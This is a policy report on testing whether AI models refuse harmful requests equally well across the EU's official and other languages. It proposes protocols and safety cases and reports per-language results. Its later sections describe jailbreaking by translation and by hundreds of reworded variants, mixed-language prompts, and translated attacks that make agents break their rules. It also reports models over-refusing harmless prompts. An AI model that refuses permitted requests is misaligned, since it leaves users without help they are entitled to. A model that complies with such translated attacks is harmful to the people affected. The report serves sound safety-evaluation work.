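Test results in Serbian would probably be a better guide to a model's behaviour in Croatian than results in Slovenian would, because speakers of Croatian and Serbian can largely understand each other. LinguaSafe includes Serbian, though its native Serbian prompts may refer to people and laws in Serbia. But Croatian has enough speakers and translators for a provider to test it directly.

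Irish and Maltese have no close relative among the official languages. Irish is a Celtic language whose nearest relatives are Scottish Gaelic and Manx. Maltese is a Semitic language related to Arabic, but it uses the Latin alphabet and has many words from Italian and Sicilian. A model might recognise a threat in Maltese if the key word comes from Italian and miss it if the word comes from Arabic, so good results in both Italian and Arabic would not show that it reliably recognises threats in Maltese. Micallef and Borg found that models without Maltese training performed little or no better in Maltese when they covered more languages.

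### What EU resources can add

The Commission's translation department, DG Translation, released an open model called the EU Institutional LLM in July 2026. According to Slator (2026), a news site for the translation industry, it is based on Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and intended to improve support for all 24 official languages. On a benchmark of EU institutional texts, it did better than the original Mixtral in every language tested, which is evidence that it can handle official documents but not that it is safe. Only legal entities based in the EU can obtain the model.

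The department has also published EU MMLU, a knowledge test with more than 1,000 questions in 16 official languages. DG Translation plans to add the other eight. Professional translators and translation students prepared the test without starting from AI translations, and revised each other's work. This process would suit a safety test because it avoids the errors of raw machine translation.

| Resource | Official EU languages | What it offers | Does it test safety? |
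|---|---|---|---|
| EU Institutional LLM | 24 | A model for EU texts | No, it is a model |
| EUROPA | 24 planned | A future open model | No, it is a model |
| EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra | 24 | Open European models | No, they are models |
| EU MMLU | 16 | A knowledge test | No, only capability |
| OpenGPT-X leaderboard | 21 | Translated tests | Mainly capability, plus a test of common misconceptions |
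| Euramis | 24 | An archive of EU translations | No, but it can help translators |
| IrishMultiJail | Irish | A safety dataset | Yes |

The EUROPA consortium, which the Commission selected in July 2026, is to build an open model for all 24 languages. Such a model could help a provider draft translations or score answers in Maltese, but a Maltese speaker would still have to check the work. A model trained on a language may still fail to recognise harmful requests in it.

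Euramis, the archive behind the EU Institutional LLM, contains professional translations of laws and policy documents. It could help translators find the correct Maltese term for a controlled drug or a type of explosive, but it is much less useful for slang, insults or the way a distressed teenager writes. The Irish part also has a shorter history, because the EU has translated all new legislation into Irish only since January 2022 (European Commission, 2026).

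Using AI to translate the prompts carries an extra risk in Irish. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) examines cases in which language models invent Irish words that a non-speaker could easily mistake for real ones.

Public test sets can also end up in training data. *TRIAIL*, an Irish quiz based on a board game, reduces this risk by giving access only on request. A shared Maltese or Irish safety set could do the same.

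### Use may outrun testing

Údarás na Gaeltachta's *AI na Gaeilge Gap Analysis and Stakeholder Insights Report* (2026) finds that Irish is still little used in AI-enabled public services and recommends voice-based chatbots for public services as one of three priorities. A written safety test would not be enough for these chatbots, because speech recognition could transcribe a request incorrectly before the model received it. There is still time to build spoken tests before such services become common.

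Testing in Maltese is urgent because OpenAI offered ChatGPT Plus, its paid subscription, to people in Malta in 2026. In 2024, the company did not yet list Maltese as a supported language. Newer models appear to be far better at Maltese, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has tested how reliably they refuse harmful requests in it. Many people in Malta will use ChatGPT in English, which reduces the risk but also makes failures in Maltese harder to notice.

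EU law may not close this gap. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act covers its search functions and may not cover ordinary conversation. The Act's wording suggests a broader reading, but if Stan is right, OpenAI might not have to assess how ChatGPT responds in Maltese to someone who mentions suicide.

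The test needs few speakers, so a shortage of them is not a good reason to skip it. The high cost estimate for a full parity test, with 600 native prompts, includes about 520 hours per language for checking translations, writing prompts and labelling answers. That is 13 weeks of full-time work for one person, or just over four weeks for a team of three. Three people also wrote the 1,020 sentence pairs in Irish-BLiMP.

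## What would a convincing demonstration contain?

A convincing demonstration would start with written claims for each language and end with published results for all 24, including any in which the test did not work. It would be good evidence about ordinary written requests but weaker evidence about determined attackers, long conversations, speech and AI agents, and the provider would have to state that limitation.

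### A protocol for providers

1. Write down a claim for each behaviour before testing. For refusals, it might be that the harmful-answer rate in every language is below 5% and at most two points above the English rate. Over-refusal, honesty and language consistency need their own limits. Lodge the claims with an outside auditor, so that nobody can move a margin after seeing the results.
2. Fix the prompts. Use one matched set in all 24 languages for comparisons with English, and a native set in each language for the absolute floor.
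3. Have speakers of each language check the prompts without seeing the model's answers. If a prompt is faulty in one language, drop it in all of them so that the sets still match.
4. Check the AI judge against human labels in every language, including English. Where the judge is too weak, have people label the answers.
5. Test the system that customers use, with its normal instructions and filters. Repeat the test with the filters off to find out how much depends on them.
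6. Publish a table with a row for each language and the uncertainty next to each rate.
7. Read the failures and explain them. A bad prompt, a wrong label and a missed refusal need different remedies. After a fix, test again with new prompts.
8. Repeat the full test for each new model, and a smaller one after any change to the filters or instructions.

Testing the finished system matters because the same model can behave differently behind another company's filters. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a way of recording evidence in which no result carries over from one deployment to another. Under that rule, a bank that builds an assistant on a tested model must still test the assistant.

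Prompts labelled harmless need checking as carefully as those labelled harmful. In a sample of prompts from Neuwinger and colleagues, experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

The published table should show harmful answers and over-refusal side by side. In the same study, the open model Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to none of 200 English requests but to 24.4% of the Greek versions. It also refused 11.7% of the harmless prompts in English and only 1.3% in Greek, so it was more permissive in Greek overall. Llama 3.3 70B was stricter in Dutch than in English. It gave harmful answers to 0.4% of Dutch requests and 13% of English ones, but refused 27.8% of harmless Dutch prompts and 0.7% of English ones.

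### An invented example

The table shows four rows of such a report. All the numbers are invented. The provider used 1,560 harmful and 600 harmless prompts in each language, and people labelled every answer to a harmful prompt. The figures in brackets are upper limits at 95% confidence.

| Language | Harmful answers | Gap to English | Unintelligible answers | Over-refusal | Answers in the user's language | Result |
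|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31, or 2.0% (2.7%) | Not applicable | 0% | 5.0% | 100% | Reference |
| Swedish | 34, or 2.2% (2.9%) | +0.2 points (+1.0) | 0% | 5.5% | 99% | Parity and floor |
| Slovak | 54, or 3.5% (4.3%) | +1.5 points (+2.4) | 1% | 6.8% | 97% | Floor only |
| Maltese | 22, or 1.4% (2.0%) | −0.6 points (+0.2) | 32% | 2.0% | 61% | No conclusion |

The provider can claim that, for requests like those in the test, the system meets the 5% floor in Swedish and is within two points of English.

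In Slovak, the system meets the floor, but the gap could be as large as 2.4 points, so the provider cannot claim parity. The best estimate of 1.5 points is inside the margin, but if that is the true gap, the provider would need about 18,000 prompts per language for a 90% chance of passing. It would do better to improve the model's refusals in Slovak and then test again.

Maltese has the lowest harmful-answer rate and would pass both tests on the numbers alone, but 500 of the answers were unintelligible, and many of those may have been failed attempts to help. Suppose the provider also found only one qualified speaker, so nobody could check that person's labels. The provider should then record "no conclusion" for Maltese and cannot claim parity in all 24 languages.

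Each language's verdict also has its own risk of error. If the true gap were exactly two points in all 23 languages, about one would pass by chance.

### From results to a safety case

A safety case explains why the results in the table are good enough to offer the product, which the table alone does not do. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The UK's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks.

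*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and describes templates that developers can reuse. A provider could write one template and fill it in for each language. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also uses warrants, which state what a step in the argument depends on, and defeaters, which record what could undo a claim. Part of the Swedish case might look like this:

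| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses harmful requests about as reliably in Swedish as in English | 34 harmful answers, against 31 in English | The Swedish prompts are milder |
| The labels are correct | Two people labelled a sample separately and agreed | Both overlooked harmful details that followed a warning |
| The prompts resemble what people in Sweden write | Swedish speakers wrote a second set | Attackers write differently |
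| The results still apply | The provider repeats the test after updates | Someone changed a filter without a new test |

Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case for linking a claim to evidence without an argument. "The model gave 34 harmful answers" supports "the model is safe for Swedish speakers" only if the prompts resemble real requests and the provider has another way to deal with the harmful answers. Two pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. If the same people label the translated and the native prompts, their blind spots will affect both results.

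The same paper criticises AI safety cases more broadly for concentrating on the moment of release. Their evidence of safety is that tests found no problem, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, which tests then help to confirm. A language safety case should therefore also describe development, including which languages the safety training covered and who checked the data.

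For Maltese, the provider could write a conditional case. In a worked example, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* argues only that a safety case for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp would be possible once certain controls and evidence are in place, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. The Maltese case would list a second labeller, far fewer unintelligible answers and a new test as conditions.

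### What the tests would miss

Safety behaviour is weakest against an attacker who keeps trying. Qwen3.5 27B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of Neuwinger and colleagues' translated prompts. But for 42% of the requests that it refused in the original English, at least one of about 870 translated and reworded versions got a harmful answer. The figure was 100% for Olmo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Apertus 70B. An attacker can use software to try hundreds of versions, which few people would do by hand.

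Qwen's failures were concentrated in some of the 200 requests. If they had been spread evenly, about 97% of the requests would have produced a harmful answer at least once. A provider can therefore look for the requests that fail repeatedly and train the model on similar ones.

Mixed-language prompts are another gap. Kanepajs and colleagues point out that the world's 7,000 languages could form millions of hybrids, far too many to test one by one. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* partly addresses this by assigning languages to separate parts of a prompt and comparing the results. A provider could start with mixtures that its users write, such as Maltese with English.

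Long conversations need their own tests, because a model that refuses a request at first may comply several messages later. Neuwinger and colleagues tested only single requests and left longer exchanges to future work. Voice assistants need tests with recorded requests in a range of regional accents.

An AI agent can cause harm through an action, such as making a payment or deleting a file, while the text of its answer may look innocent. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for agents, found that plain translations of English attacks were enough to make agents break their rules. Even GPT-5 mini resisted attacks better in English than in translation. The paper recommends testing agents in several languages before deployment, especially when their input is mostly ordinary language rather than code.

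### Cheaper alternatives to full testing

A provider could declare that it supports only the languages it has tested. This changes little if the model still answers in the others, as GPT-4o did in 2024 in Maltese, which was then unsupported. Completely blocking a language would prevent more harm, but it would shut out people who speak no other language well, and anyone with a translation tool could get around it. Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no provider that had completely blocked a language.

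Warnings are easy to add and could help people who want correct answers. The parent asking in Lithuanian about paracetamol might check the dose elsewhere after reading that the assistant is less reliable in that language. But a warning will not stop anyone who wants a harmful answer, and it reveals where the safeguards may be weak.

Stricter filters in untested languages would block more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, and without a test nobody would know how many. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a cautious model, refused between 20% and 38% of Neuwinger and colleagues' harmless prompts, depending on which official EU language was used.

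The provider could also monitor complaints and incidents by language. This would catch problems that no tester thought of, but people who get the harmful answer they wanted do not complain. Small languages also produce too few complaints to reveal a pattern. Suppose a service receives 100 complaints a month about its German answers and has one Maltese conversation for every 200 in German. At the same complaint rate, it would receive one Maltese complaint every two months, and could take a year or more to notice that the rate had doubled.

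These measures make sense as a stopgap for a language like Maltese in the example, provided the company sets a date for a proper test.

### Who should test?

Providers have to do most of the testing, because they can test a system before release and fix the problems they find. But a provider that also chooses the prompts and decides what to publish has a conflict of interest, so outsiders need to check its work.

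*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators choose their methods, draw their own conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing power. The evaluators must also be able to repeat the tests and sustain the work over time. A university team that depends on free credits from the provider would meet only some of these conditions, even though it is outside the company.

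National institutes could supply speakers of each language, as they have in joint tests by government institutes, though those tests also had shortcomings. In the first multilingual exercise, Singapore ran all the tests on its own platform, while other institutes annotated and analysed answers in their languages. In the later exercise on agents, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running models itself. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work.

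The EU has a similar problem. France is the only member state with its own institute in the network, and Adan and colleagues cite the EU AI Office as their example of a body that ran tests designed by others.

The AI Office has legal powers that no other evaluator has, but few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office could begin by asking providers for existing safety results by language. It sent them its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and could ask for these results in a later one. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent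 external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Those qualifications should include fluency in the language of the test.

Under a sensible division of labour, providers would run the full protocol, and national bodies or universities would write prompts and check labels in their own languages. The AI Office would set the method and repeat some of the tests.

### Shared prompts and leaks

A shared set of prompts would save each provider from translating the same requests. Neuwinger and colleagues have published one with 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including all 24 official ones. AI models translated the prompts and did most of the checking. The human study covered only 11 languages, with one or two raters in each, so a provider would still need speakers of each language to review the prompts it used.

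The opposite policy is to keep the prompts private, as Kanepajs and colleagues did with their translations. If published prompts leak into training data, a model might refuse all of them in Slovak but answer a similar prompt it had not seen.

One compromise is a public set for practice and a private set of the same kind for the official test. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of the public prompts and 6% of the private ones, the public prompts would probably have leaked into its training data. Testers could check that the two sets are equally hard by trying both on a model trained before the public set was published. A provider's servers process every prompt that a tester sends, so the testing agreement would have to forbid the provider from keeping the private prompts, and the testers should replace some of them every year.

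### Reporting first, thresholds later

Kanepajs and colleagues propose that the EU require reporting before it sets any pass mark. Providers of systemic-risk models would report how capable each model is in the 24 official languages and how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks in all languages. The researchers thought it premature to require a particular score because there was no agreed test. Reports would still let people compare models in their own language and give developers a reason to compete. EU emissions rules developed this way, with disclosure first and stricter limits later. They also call for outside auditors who can examine more than a model's inputs and outputs.

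One objection is the burden on companies. Kanepajs and colleagues reply that the rule would cover only the largest models and would not require any particular result. They think the benefits could exceed the costs by several orders of magnitude, but accept that the costs still need to be estimated. A full test of refusals would cost $50,000 to $870,000, so their reply is convincing for the official languages. It is less convincing for "all languages", which sets no clear limit on how many to test. A more workable rule would require full results in the official languages and a documented search for other languages where safety behaviour is weak.

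False assurance is the more serious objection. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and a compulsory table could become the same thing. A provider that chose its own prompts could choose easy ones, and its low rates would look like proof of safety. Readers also couldn't compare those rates with a competitor's. The EU could prevent much of this without setting a pass mark by prescribing the method, including shared prompts, human checks and an upper limit next to every rate.

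Publishing which languages are weak might also help attackers, though they can find these languages anyway, since tests like the 2024 one cost little. Providers could still publish only the overall rates and give the detailed results for each type of harm to the AI Office alone.

### Languages without official status

A report on 24 languages would leave out many people who live in the EU. Spain wants Catalan, Basque and Galician to become official languages, but ministers spent seven minutes on the question on 22 September 2026 and took no decision, according to Catalan News' *EU again discusses official-language status for Catalan without reaching decision* (2026). The list may also grow to include Montenegrin if Montenegro joins the EU, which could happen in 2028, and Albanian if Albania joins.

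The languages of immigrant communities have no such route. *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic* (Haj Taleb, 2026) estimates that 1.1% of EU residents, about five million people, can speak Arabic. Latvian, Irish and Maltese together have 2.2 million first-language speakers in the EU.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested several of these languages. The table gives the share of translated harmful requests that three open models answered harmfully, with Spanish and Greek for comparison.

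| Language | Official in the EU | Olmo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Yes | 2.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Greek | Yes | 24.4% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| Catalan | No | 6.7% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Galician | No | 4.8% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Basque | No | 18.2% | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Russian | No | 5.7% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Ukrainian | No | 17.9% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Arabic | No | 13.9% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
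| Turkish | No | 14.1% | 11.5% | 3.1% |

All three models did worse in Catalan than in Spanish, so good results in Spanish would not show that a model is safe for Catalan speakers. But official EU status is a poor guide to risk, since Olmo was much safer in Arabic and Turkish, which are not official EU languages, than in Greek, which is.

Haj Taleb proposes changing the Digital Services Act so that very large platforms and search engines must cover any language that enough people in the EU use on their service. Arabic would come first, and Turkish, Ukrainian, Urdu, Chinese and Russian could follow. Providers would include these languages in their risk assessments and report the same moderation figures for them as for official languages. The proposal is about content moderation, but the threshold would suit chatbots too, because a provider can count its conversations in each language.

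A threshold based on use should only add languages to the official 24. If it could also remove them, Irish and Maltese might be the first dropped. The threshold would also leave open what counts as a language. Arabic has many dialects, so a provider that tested only the standard written form would not know how its model responds to someone who writes in Moroccan Arabic.
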